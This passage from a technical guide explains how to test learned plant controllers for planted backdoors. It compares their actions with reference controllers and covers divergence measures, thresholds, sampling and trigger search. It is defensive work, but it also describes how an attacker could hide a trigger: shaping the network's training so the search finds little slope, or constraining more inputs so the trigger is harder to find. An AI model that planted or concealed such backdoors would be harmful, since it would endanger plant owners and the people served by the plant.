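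However, controllers developed separately may still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write a program from the same specification that would decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had checked very thoroughly.

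Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

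About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

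The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to others. The result probably applies to controllers to some extent, since a plant also has conditions that are hard for anyone to control well. A reference is unlikely to reproduce a planted payload by accident. But an attacker with a copy of the operator rule could look for states where the rule already gives a bad answer and put the trigger region there.

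Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes an analysis with Susan Brilliant of how much shared errors weaken a comparison. Let *r* be the fraction of a fault's failures in which the other program gives the same wrong output. Finding the fault then takes up to

1 / (1 − r)

times as many tests as it would if the tester always knew the right output. The factor is 2 when r is 0.5 and 50 when r is 0.98. When r is 1, the comparison never finds the fault.

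In the example plant, a random sample hits the trigger region about once in 125,000 draws. If the rule were wrong in the same way in half of that region, the tester would need about 250,000 draws on average to see a divergence. A partly flawed reference is therefore still useful. Brilliant and Knight also describe a nuclear reactor protection system whose developers compared two versions after finishing all their other checks. They found another 18 errors this way, about 14% of all those they detected.

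A tester cannot realistically prove that a reference is independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. The best an owner can do is keep the people, data and plant models behind the two controllers separate.

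### Using several references

Running several references helps show whether a disagreement comes from the learned controller or from a faulty reference. Suppose the operator rule gives 7.0 °C, a model-predictive controller gives 7.8 °C, and the learned controller gives 12 °C. The two references differ by 0.8 °C, which roughly indicates how much sound controllers might vary in that state. The learned controller is 4.2 °C from the nearer reference. If the model-predictive controller had given 11.5 °C, the rule would need checking too.

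Agreement between references also reduces false alarms. In the example plant, the learned controller differs widely from the rule in about 2,000 of 100,000 states for innocent reasons. Suppose it also differs widely from a second reference in about 2,000 states, again for innocent reasons. If the two sets of states were unrelated, only about 40 states would appear in both. The sets are probably related, because both references may lack the same information, such as tomorrow's electricity price. If the overlap were ten times larger, roughly the excess that Knight and Leveson found, it would be about 400 states, which is still far fewer than 2,000.

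AI coding agents have made extra references easy to write, but these references share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 69 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs in different languages used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains those points.

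Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also tested voting, using twelve mostly small or older language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when the same model wrote all three. The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the allowed range.

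An owner who has an AI system write the references should therefore use different models and avoid any that the supplier used for its own code. An engineer should still check by hand how each reference behaves in unusual conditions, because a trigger region may well lie in those conditions.

A majority vote is less suitable for the backdoor test itself. Two references that share a bad plant model could outvote a sound operator rule and make the payload look normal. If the test flags the learned controller only when it differs from every reference, one corrupted reference would be enough to hide the backdoor. The tester should measure the divergence from each reference separately, and investigate large divergences from the most independent reference even when the others agree with the learned controller.

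## Measuring how far two controllers' actions differ

Once both controllers receive the same plant state, the tester can subtract one action from the other. The tester then has to scale each difference, because a gap of 5 is large for a water temperature in °C but small for a valve opening in per cent. The tester also has to compare the difference with what the learned controller normally does in similar conditions, because a gap of 2 °C may be routine at one load and very unusual at another.

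### Differences in a single plant state

The basic measure divides each difference by the range of the output. For output *i* in plant state *s*:

dᵢ(s) = (bᵢ(s) − rᵢ(s)) / (highest allowed value − lowest allowed value)

The example plant's set-point can go from 5 to 12 °C. The payload's 5 °C gap is 71% of that 7 °C range, and the learned controller's usual limit of 1.5 °C is 21%. If a controller has several outputs, the tester keeps the largest absolute scaled difference, because an average could hide one large difference among many small ones.

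Benazet, Ricca and colleagues used this measure on a power tool in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025). The tool needs a new motor command every millisecond, but their model-predictive controller took 116 milliseconds on average to calculate one, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. They simulated 35,000 runs with the network controlling the tool. At every step they queried both controllers in the same state, scaled the differences by the output ranges and kept the largest. The difference stayed below 2% throughout 97.99% of the runs.

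The scaled difference can mislead because an actuator's range is a poor guide to its effect. Opening a simple valve from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the flow, while opening it from 90% to 95% adds only about 6%, even though the scaled difference is the same. A pump that normally runs between 60% and 65% of full speed is behaving strangely at 75%, but the gap is only about a tenth of its range.

The distance to the reference's action is also misleading when the reference has several equally good actions, such as running either of two identical chillers. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the distance to the nearest optimal action, which is zero for either chiller. Running both chillers at half power gives a distance above zero, unless that is also optimal. A network trained to minimise squared error on examples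 of both choices tends to output such an average, so a large distance may reflect poor training rather than a backdoor.

### Several actuators at once

Suppose the learned controller in the example also set the speed of the chilled-water pumps. Warmer water needs more flow, so a controller that chose warmer water than the rule would usually choose a higher pump speed too. Warmer water with a lower pump speed would be much stranger, because the building would lose cooling in two ways. The largest scaled difference could be the same in both cases.

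A covariance-weighted distance, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance, distinguishes them:

D(s) = √[(d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ)]

Here *d* is the list of differences in state *s*, μ is the list of their usual values, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each difference varies and how they vary together. With two outputs, let z₁ and z₂ be the differences from their usual values in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation. The formula becomes:

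D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If a set-point and a pump speed have a correlation of 0.9 and both are two standard deviations above their usual values, the distance is 2.1. If the set-point is two standard deviations above and the pump speed is two below, the distance is 8.9. Changing the units of an output does not change the distance (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017, *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*), so the tester doesn't have to choose a range for each actuator.

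This distance exaggerates tiny differences when two outputs nearly always move together. If two pumps' settings have a correlation of 0.999, and the controllers differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each pump but in opposite directions, the distance is 4.5. The tester can avoid this by merging such outputs into one.

A large departure in one output can also go unnoticed when the distance combines many outputs. A common cut-off is the distance that normal data exceed 2.5% of the time, which is 2.2 for one output and 4.8 for twelve, the number BCOOLER controlled. A departure of three standard deviations is well above the cut-off for a single output. But if it occurs in one of twelve uncorrelated outputs and the other eleven behave normally, the distance is typically about 4.5, so the departure is not flagged. A tester should therefore check each output separately as well as the combined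 distance.

### Single actions and whole runs

Comparing single actions is quick and shows which plant state produced a gap, but it doesn't show how the gap affects the plant. Suppose making the supply water 1 °C warmer eventually warms the rooms by 0.5 °C, with about 63% of the change arriving in the first hour. If the payload makes the water 5 °C warmer for a single five-minute step, the rooms warm by about 0.2 °C and then recover. If a learned controller keeps the water 1 °C too warm all day, the rooms become 0.5 °C warmer and stay that way until evening, although each action looks ordinary.

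Small differences matter even more in plants that store something, because they accumulate. In the district cooling plant that Guo and colleagues simulated, water could flow into or out of the cold-water tank at up to 30 kg per second. An extra outflow of 1 kg per second is less than 2% of the range between full inflow and full outflow, but over ten hours it removes 36 tonnes of water, enough for 20 minutes of full discharge when electricity is most expensive.

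Small errors can also compound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even on a plant where disturbances die away quickly. In one simulation, sending no commands caused larger errors than the learned controllers did at first, but smaller ones by the end. They designed this plant to be difficult, and showed that sufficiently varied training data can prevent the growth. Still, a small difference between two controllers' actions in every tested state does not prove that they will control the plant similarly.

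A tester can compare single actions to find a state where two controllers disagree, then start a *rollout* there, which is a simulated run of the plant from a given state under a given controller. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* with two learned drivers that had to merge into another lane. They ran one driver until the two chose different actions, then followed each from that state for a fixed number of steps and compared where they ended up. If both drivers were confident in their choices and rated the starting state and their own outcomes about equally, the researchers attributed the disagreement to preference, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it.

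Those ratings came from the drivers' own estimates of future reward. A tester should not trust a suspect network's estimates, and a PID loop makes none, so the tester has to use the plant model to predict energy use, temperatures and broken limits.

Comparing rollouts by total reward can let effects cancel. For example, energy saved while the payload is active may offset the penalty for damp rooms. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared total rewards for well-trained controllers and flagged every case in which a second learned controller scored higher from the same start, which gave about 2,500 cases per simulated task on average. Their method allows for a minimum gap in reward, but they set it to zero. A tester who did the same could have thousands of harmless differences to examine.

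Comparing the plant's measurements over time gives more detail. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that includes both the largest gap at any moment and the total gap over the run. In the room-temperature example, the payload's single step produces a total gap of about 0.2 degree-hours, while a steady difference of 0.5 °C for 24 hours produces 12 degree-hours. The largest gap is better for finding brief, severe events, and the total is better for finding slow ones.

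Once two rollouts diverge, their controllers act in different plant states, so a difference between their actions is hard to interpret. Benazet and colleagues avoided this by having only the network control the simulated tool and querying the model-predictive controller in each state the network reached. A tester can compare actions the same way and use separate rollouts only to compare measurements.

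### Allowing for small timing shifts

Two good controllers may do the same thing a few minutes apart. Suppose that the supply water is briefly warm each time a second chiller starts, and that the two rollouts produce these temperatures at five-minute intervals:

- learned controller: 7, 7, 9, 9, 7 °C
- reference controller: 7, 9, 9, 7, 7 °C

The largest gap at any one time is 2 °C, although the only real difference is a five-minute delay.

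Engineers face the same problem in conformance testing, which checks whether two versions of a system, such as a design model and the finished product, behave alike. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow a time shift τ and a difference in value ε. For a plant with one mode of operation, two runs *y* and *y′* are close if every point in each run has a partner in the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. For a chosen τ, the distance from *y* to *y′* is

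max over t of [ min over |t′ − t| < τ of |y(t) − y′(t′)| ]

The tester calculates this in both directions and keeps the larger result. With τ just over five minutes, the distance between the two chiller runs is zero. A 12 °C payload would still produce a large distance, because the reference run would contain no action close to it.

However, two points in one run can be matched to the same point in the other. If the learned controller's run has two spikes within ten minutes and the reference run has only one, both can match that one. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) uses a stricter distance that prevents this. It stretches or compresses the time axis of one run without changing the order of events, then takes the larger of the biggest time shift and the biggest remaining gap in value. The distance is the smallest result over all such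 adjustments. On two simulated water tanks, it was up to 38% lower than the largest gap in value between the runs at the same moment.

Differences in timing and value need a common scale before they can be combined into one distance. For an aircraft's pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues could accept a delay of about 0.5 seconds or an error of 0.08 radians, so they counted each as a distance of 1. They compared the original controller with digital versions that updated at different intervals. The distance rose from 0.012 with updates every 0.01 seconds to 1.51 with updates every 0.5 seconds. In another test, they found a large distance between two engine models that both met the written requirements for overshoot and settling time. A backdoor's payload could likewise change a plant's behaviour considerably without breaking any written limit.

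Before looking at the results, the tester should set the allowed time shift based on what the plant can tolerate. A ten-minute delay may be harmless when starting a chiller but dangerous in an emergency shutdown. If the allowed shift is too large, the comparison will miss a payload that only delays an action.

### Subtracting the expected difference

All of these measures still include legitimate differences, which the tester can reduce by predicting them. Let D(s) = b(s) − r(s) be the signed difference in a plant state. The tester fits a smooth function m(s), the *expected difference*, to the differences in many states and subtracts it. What remains is the *residual divergence*:

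e(s) = D(s) − m(s)

In the example plant, a simple model could use the load L and the wet-bulb temperature W:

m(s) = a₀ + a₁L + a₂W + a₃L² + a₄LW + a₅W²

The tester chooses the six coefficients that best fit the data. The surface can bend gradually as load and humidity change, but it cannot rise by 4 °C and fall again within a band 2% wide without fitting most other states badly.

Suppose that near the trigger region the learned controller normally runs the water 1 °C warmer than the rule, and that the residuals there have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The payload has a raw divergence of 5 °C, so its residual is 5 − 1 = 4 °C, or ten standard deviations. A subtler payload that sets the water to 9 °C has a raw divergence of 2 °C and a residual of 1 °C, or only 2.5 standard deviations.

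Keeping the gap's sign matters because the subtraction that accounts for the usual warm settings can then also reveal an unusually cold one. If the learned controller chose water 1 °C colder than the rule in these conditions, the raw gap would be well within its usual 1.5 °C, but the residual would be −2 °C, or five standard deviations.

The spread may also change with the plant state. Luo and colleagues suggested that a learned controller has more freedom at low load. If the standard deviation were 0.6 °C there, a residual of 4 °C would be 6.7 standard deviations instead of ten. The tester can estimate the spread separately for different load ranges if each contains enough data.

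The model should include only inputs with a plausible connection to the learned controller's legitimate strategy. For example, adding the time of day might account for pre-cooling. A model that is too simple leaves many legitimate behaviors like this in the residuals, and the tester has to examine them by hand, while one that is too flexible can learn the backdoor, which then won't show up in the residuals.

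### Keeping the backdoor out of the fit

When states are drawn evenly from the input space, the trigger region has almost no effect on the simple model. It contains eight states in a million, each with an extra 4 °C, so it raises the average difference by about 0.00003 °C. Flexible models and uneven data can make the effect large enough to matter. The data may be uneven because the plant spent several hours in the trigger region, or because the tester took extra samples near a suspicious state.

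Suppose a flexible model averages the differences at the 20 nearest states, of which 15 are clean and five are in the trigger region. The difference averages 1 °C in the clean states and 5 °C in the trigger states, so the model predicts 2 °C and the payload's residual falls from 4 to 3 °C. The trigger states also increase the standard deviation from 0.4 to about 1.8 °C. The payload is then less than two standard deviations from the prediction, instead of ten.

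Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call this masking. In their example, four of five measurements of a length are close to 6.3 and the other is wrongly recorded as 63.1. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, because it has shifted the mean and inflated the standard deviation. When they replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a measure based on the median distance from the median, the wrong value's score rises to 1,277.5.

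In the 20-state example, the median difference would stay close to 1 °C, and the payload would again stand out. For a model with several inputs, Rousseeuw and Hubert describe *least trimmed squares*, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of only the *h* smallest squared residuals. If *h* is three-quarters of the data, the worst-fitting quarter is left out of the sum and cannot distort the fitted surface. In their example of 47 stars, four giants reverse the slope of an ordinary fitted line, but the robust line follows the main group and the giants have large residuals.

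The covariance-weighted distance needs similar protection from outliers. Hubert and colleagues calculate the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the data points. In a set of 59 wines with 13 chemical measurements each, this revealed seven clear outliers that the ordinary method missed. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to a learned controller's observations, but not to its actions.

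Robust methods assume that most of the data are clean. If 12 of the 20 nearest states were in the trigger region, the median would be 5 °C, and the model would treat the payload as normal and the clean states as suspicious.

As another safeguard, the tester can fit the model to some of the data and calculate residuals only for the rest. Leaving out a whole block of the input space, such as all loads between 75% and 85%, works better than a random split, which would put neighbouring trigger states on both sides. The model then predicts the differences in that block from the surrounding states. Predictions across such a gap are less accurate, so the spread increases and quiet payloads become harder to detect. The tester can repeat the process for the other blocks.

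### Setting the threshold

The tester next decides how large a residual has to be before someone investigates it. If clean residuals follow a normal distribution centered on zero, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 0.27% of them, and a threshold of 2.5 would flag about 1.24%. In a sample of 100,000 plant states, that is about 270 or 1,240 false alarms. Checking them one by one at ten minutes each would take about 45 or 207 hours, although grouping nearby states would reduce the work.

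A threshold of three is still a large improvement over raw divergence, which flagged about 2,000 states in the example. It would easily catch the 12 °C payload but miss the 9 °C one. A threshold of 2.5 would put the 9 °C payload exactly at the threshold, so a small error in the fitted model could determine whether the test catches it. Lowering the threshold to two would catch it more reliably but produce about 4,550 false alarms.

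These figures are probably optimistic, because real residuals tend to have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Sensor faults, chillers switching on and poorly trained regions can produce large differences in a few states. Benazet and colleagues' network had an average torque error of 0.093%, but in about 2% of runs at least one output's error reached 2% at some point. Hubert and colleagues also warn that the standard cut-off for their distance often flags too many points.

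The table compares a normal distribution with a common heavy-tailed one, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms per 100,000 clean states, normal | False alarms per 100,000 clean states, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,550 | 4,050 |
| 2.5 | 1,240 | 2,270 |
| 3 | 270 | 1,380 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 320 |
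| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 42 |

At a threshold of three, heavy tails produce about five times as many false alarms as normal residuals would. They also make the 12 °C payload less conclusive than it seemed. Out of 100,000 states, 42 clean ones would have residuals of at least ten standard deviations, where normal residuals would produce practically none. An average of only 0.8 states would come from the trigger region.

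The tester can set the threshold directly from clean residuals, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Qin and colleagues do this with *conformal prediction*, which uses the rank order of past values. The tester collects *n* clean residuals that were not used to fit the model and sorts them by absolute value, from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 9,999 residuals and a rate of 0.1%, this is the 9,990th value. A rate of 0.001% requires at least 99,999 clean residuals.

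The guarantee holds on average, and only if the new states come from the same source as the old ones. A threshold based on ordinary plant logs may be wrong for artificial states that the plant rarely visits. Consecutive log entries are also very similar, so 9,999 of them contain much less information than 9,999 independent states. For inputs an attacker could manipulate, Qin and colleagues use a separate definition based on the largest distance over all possible inputs, which is much harder to check.

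It is also hard to guarantee that data are clean when the suspect controller produced them. One or two trigger states in an even sample of 100,000 would barely move a threshold that leaves 100 states above it. But if the plant spent hours in the trigger region, its log could contain enough trigger states to raise the threshold above the payload.

The threshold can also come from the plant's tolerance. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) starts from a model-predictive controller designed to withstand errors in its commands up to a known size. According to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a network that imitates this controller passes a test run only if its largest error stays within that size. The review also describes a later network that struggled to pass at high probability levels but worked well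 in practice.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* treats the difference between the two controllers in the same way, as a disturbance that the reference must withstand. In the example plant, engineers might calculate that the rooms stay dry if the water is no more than 1.5 °C warmer than the rule's set-point. The tester would then investigate the 9 °C payload because its raw divergence of 2 °C exceeds that limit, even though its residual is only 2.5 standard deviations. Using both thresholds would catch more payloads, but it would also flag the legitimate strategies that depart furthest from the rule.

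## Choosing which plant states to test

A comparison can expose a backdoor only if the tester tests at least one plant state inside the trigger region. In the example plant, that region fills eight millionths of the input space, so the choice of states matters more than the choice of distance. The tester can take states from the plant's records, simulated runs or a program that generates combinations of inputs, but each source misses some triggers.

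### Operating logs and simulated runs

The operating log is the easiest source of test states. A year of records taken every five minutes gives about 105,000 plant states, all of them physically possible. But the log contains only states that the plant has already been in, and consecutive records are very similar.

Logs are especially poor at covering inputs that people choose. The example trigger requires a supply-air set-point between 0.45 and 0.47. If the operators have only ever used 0.40 and 0.60, ten years of logs will contain no trigger states. An attacker might choose such a trigger because it would not go off by accident during acceptance tests, and anyone able to change the set-point could activate it on a day with the right load and weather.

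The tester can partly fix this by altering the log. For each record, the tester keeps the other five inputs unchanged and tries 51 supply-air set-points, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. This turns a year of records into 5.4 million states. If load and wet-bulb temperature were spread evenly, about 42 of the original records would have both values inside the trigger's bands, and each of those would produce a trigger state. The altered states are slightly unrealistic because a new supply-air set-point would soon change the valve positions too. The tester should therefore confirm any hit in simulation.

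Simulated runs can add weather and demand that have not yet occurred at the plant. The tester needs runs under both controllers, because each takes the plant to different states. In Guo and colleagues' district cooling plant, for example, the classical rule sometimes emptied the cold-water tank before the electricity price peaked. Runs under the rule alone could therefore easily miss a trigger that requires a full tank at a high price. Runs under the rule are still useful, because when the owner switches to the learned controller, it starts from whatever state the rule has left.

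*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* describes a test for learned controllers that imitate an existing one. The test draws each run's starting state independently and counts the whole run as one pass or fail, because the steps within a run depend on each other. A thousand simulated one-day runs therefore count as 1,000 independent samples, even though they contain 288,000 steps. According to *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, the test starts runs only from states where the original controller can keep the plant within its limits. That is reasonable for judging an imitator, but a search for backdoors should also start runs from states where the original controller can't.

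### Even coverage and rare combinations

A program can also draw each input uniformly from its whole range. This can produce set-points nobody has used and weather the site has never had, but it also produces many impossible plant states, such as a full cooling load with every coil valve closed.

Testers of learned controllers usually exclude conditions in which no controller could succeed. For example, Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tested a simulated self-parking car and did not allow a parked vehicle in the target space.

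In a search for backdoors, it is safer to test impossible states separately than to drop them. An attacker who can falsify a sensor reading can use a combination that the plant would never produce as a trigger, which would then never be activated by accident. The operator rule in the example plant can still serve as the reference for these states because it depends only on the load, but a model-predictive controller might find no plan for them.

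Some combinations are possible but rare, such as a very high load on a cool, dry evening when a conference fills the building. Others are rare because a good controller avoids them. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, found states of this kind in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program searched for a sequence of actions that finished a level, and backtracked whenever a sequence ended in failure. The points it backtracked to are *boundary states*, where one action leads to failure and another does not. The researchers then placed a learned controller near these states to see whether it escaped. They also randomly altered successful runs to bring the controller into unfamiliar states, and compared its average performance from there with that of the altered runs.

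In a chilled-water plant, the boundary states would be those where the rooms are already close to the humidity limit. These states are worth testing more because a payload does the most harm there. But an attacker does not have to put the trigger near a limit.

| Source of states | Triggers it can reach | Triggers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating log | Conditions the plant has already met | Unused set-points, unusual weather, false sensor readings |
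| Log with altered set-points | The same conditions with any set-point | Unusual weather, false sensor readings |
| Simulated runs under both controllers | Conditions that either controller brings about, including gradual sequences | Conditions outside the simulator's weather and demand |
| Even coverage | Any combination of a few inputs | Narrow combinations of many inputs, sequences |
| Boundary states | Triggers that cause harm quickly | Triggers far from the plant's limits |

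### Triggers that depend on a sequence

Some learned controllers store values between steps or take earlier readings as inputs. A sequence of readings can trigger a backdoor in such a controller. For example, the backdoor might activate after the supply-air set-point goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back within 15 minutes. Each reading is ordinary, so testing readings one at a time would miss the backdoor.

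If the controller takes earlier readings as inputs, the tester can sample them like the other inputs. A recurrent network is harder to test because it carries internal values from one step to the next. It is better to reset the network and feed it whole sequences of readings than to set those values at random, since most random combinations would never arise in use.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Suppose the tester divides the set-point range into ten levels and the trigger is one particular sequence of four levels. A random sequence has a one in 10,000 chance of matching, so the tester needs about 30,000 sequences for a 95% chance of a match. For a trigger of eight levels, the tester would need about 300 million.

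Physical limits on the plant narrow the search for triggers. A building's load cannot go from 20% to 80% and back in ten minutes, so unless the attacker can also falsify readings, a fast trigger has to use inputs that people or computers can change quickly, such as set-points, on-off switches and manual overrides. The tester can generate sequences of those inputs first. For slow triggers, such as two weeks of high load, long simulated runs are the only practical source of test states.

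### How many states to draw

As in the earlier check on imitators, the tester needs the chance that a random sample misses every bad state. If one randomly drawn state falls inside the trigger region with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester chooses an acceptable chance of missing, δ, and sets (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Taking logarithms gives n = ln δ / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

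n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

For the example plant, a 5% chance of missing requires about 374,000 draws, in line with the earlier estimate. A 1% chance requires about 576,000.

The number of draws needed depends far more on how many inputs the trigger constrains than on δ. Each additional input with a band 2% wide multiplies the number of draws by 50. The table is based on even sampling, a 95% chance of at least one hit, and a model-predictive reference controller that takes 50 milliseconds per state on one processor.

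| Inputs the trigger constrains | p | Draws needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 150 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 374,000 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 19 million | 11 days |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 936 million | 18 months |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 47 billion | 74 years |

A faster reference controller shortens the test considerably. If the learned controller and the operator rule together take 10 microseconds per state, they can process 936 million states in under three hours. The model-predictive controller can then be run only on the 2% of states where their outputs differ widely, as suggested earlier, which takes about 11 days instead of the 18 months needed for all the states. An attacker can cancel this gain by adding one more input to the trigger.

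The tester does not know p in advance and has to decide how small a region is worth finding. The value of p also depends on where the test states come from. A region that fills eight millionths of the input space may contain no states from the operating log, in which case p is zero for tests drawn from that log.

The tester needs fewer draws if they sample only states where a payload would matter. For example, water at 12 °C does little harm when the load is low. If the tester samples only states with a load above 50%, each draw is twice as likely to hit the example trigger, and 187,000 draws are enough.

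Drawing at random also wastes effort, because some states land close together and leave gaps elsewhere. A planned set of states can avoid the gaps. The tester takes every combination of three whole numbers a, b and c from 0 to 52, and for each combination gives input number k (from 1 to 6) the level

(a + bk + ck²) mod 53

where "mod 53" means the remainder after dividing by 53. The 53 levels divide the input's range evenly. Because 53 is a prime number, the levels of any three inputs determine a, b and c, so every combination of levels of any three inputs occurs exactly once. The levels are 1.9% of the range apart, which means that any trigger made of three bands 2% wide must contain one of the states. The set has 53³ = 148,877 states, about 40% of the number of random draws, and is certain to hit such a trigger.

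The guarantee covers only triggers of that width on at most three inputs. Covering bands 1% wide on three inputs takes 101 levels and about 1.03 million states, and covering bands 2% wide on five inputs takes about 418 million states. The tester should also shift all the levels by a random amount, so that an attacker who knows the method cannot fit a narrower trigger between them.

The tester still has to distinguish hits from false alarms. With 374,000 random draws, the expected number of hits is three. If the residuals have the heavy tails described earlier, about 157 clean states in the same sample will be at least ten standard deviations from the prediction. The tester can draw more states around each of these roughly 160 states, for instance by moving one input at a time through 100 values. This takes 96,000 extra comparisons with the rule, or about a second of computing, and outlines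 each region to investigate. In the example trigger region, the divergence drops abruptly when load, wet-bulb temperature or supply-air set-point leaves its narrow band, while the other three inputs do not affect the payload.

### Searching for large divergences

So far the tester has chosen the states without looking at any results. A search instead uses the divergences it has already measured to choose the next state. *DeBackdoor* (2025), on searching for triggers in neural networks, compares several ways to do this. Hill climbing keeps moving to a better neighbouring candidate until there isn't one. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate so it can escape a local peak. Gradient methods use the network's weights to calculate which change to the input would raise the score fastest.

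Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, made an early use of gradients to find disagreements between neural networks. They took three networks trained for the same job and started from an input that all three classified in the same way. Their program picked one network at random and changed the input step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

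where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The program stopped when the chosen network's answer differed from the others'. Constraints kept the inputs realistic, for instance by allowing an image only to become lighter or darker as a whole. Across 15 networks, Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors, at an average rate of about one per second on a laptop. One driving network steered left correctly in one image and right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

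The neuron term is there because a search that only increases disagreement may keep finding the same fault. It might also help find backdoors that use neurons that stay inactive in ordinary plant states, since trying to activate those neurons could move the search towards the trigger region. Pei and colleagues did not test this. Their program also counts a neuron as covered once any test has activated it, so the neuron term would not direct the search towards a trigger that needs an unusual combination of neurons that are each active in ordinary states.

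To adapt the method to a controller, the tester would replace the confidence terms with the residual divergence. This works well for faults that grow gradually, such as a set-point that drifts further from the rule as humidity rises. It works poorly for a sharp trigger, because outside the trigger region the backdoored controller acts like a clean one. The slope of the divergence there depends only on the legitimate difference between the clean controller and the rule, so it contains no information about where the trigger is. Moving the load into its trigger band also gives no useful signal while the humidity is outside its own band, because the payload appears only when all three inputs are in their bands.

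A neural network's output is usually continuous, so some slope must exist at the edge. Suppose that at a distance x outside one face of the box, the payload still adds

4 / (1 + e^(x/w)) °C

to the set-point, where w describes how gradual the edge is. With w = 0.001, the payload adds about 0.0002 °C at a distance of 0.01. At a distance of 0.05 it adds less than a computer's ordinary rounding error. A climb would therefore have to start within about 0.01 of the box, a zone that fills 0.04³ of the input space, or 64 millionths. If each climb takes 20 steps, it has less chance of finding the trigger than 20 random draws, which have a combined chance of 160 in a million.

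If the slope instead reached 0.1 beyond the box, the zone would fill about 1% of the input space. About 280 climbs, or 5,600 steps, would then give a 95% chance of success, provided that legitimate differences did not draw the climbs elsewhere.

How gradual the edge is depends on how the attacker trained the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) examined a text classifier whose trigger was a sentence. After moderate or cautious training, the area around the trigger had plenty of slope for a search to follow. After aggressive training, most of that slope was gone over a large area. The cautiously trained version was still hard to detect because the search's loss, a measure of how badly a candidate trigger works, was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training. A search could therefore have reached the true trigger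 without identifying it as the trigger.

Those results are for text, and the same training settings may not have the same effect on a controller. But the results suggest that an attacker has some control over the slope, and the attacker can run the same search before delivering the network.

A known incident makes the search much easier. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that it is very hard to find a trigger by searching from clean images, because the loss is so uneven. With a few examples of the attack, analysts can add a term to the loss that guides the search towards the trigger, and can reuse that term to scan other networks for the same type of backdoor. If a plant has ever behaved strangely, its owner should therefore keep the full plant state from that moment and start the search there.

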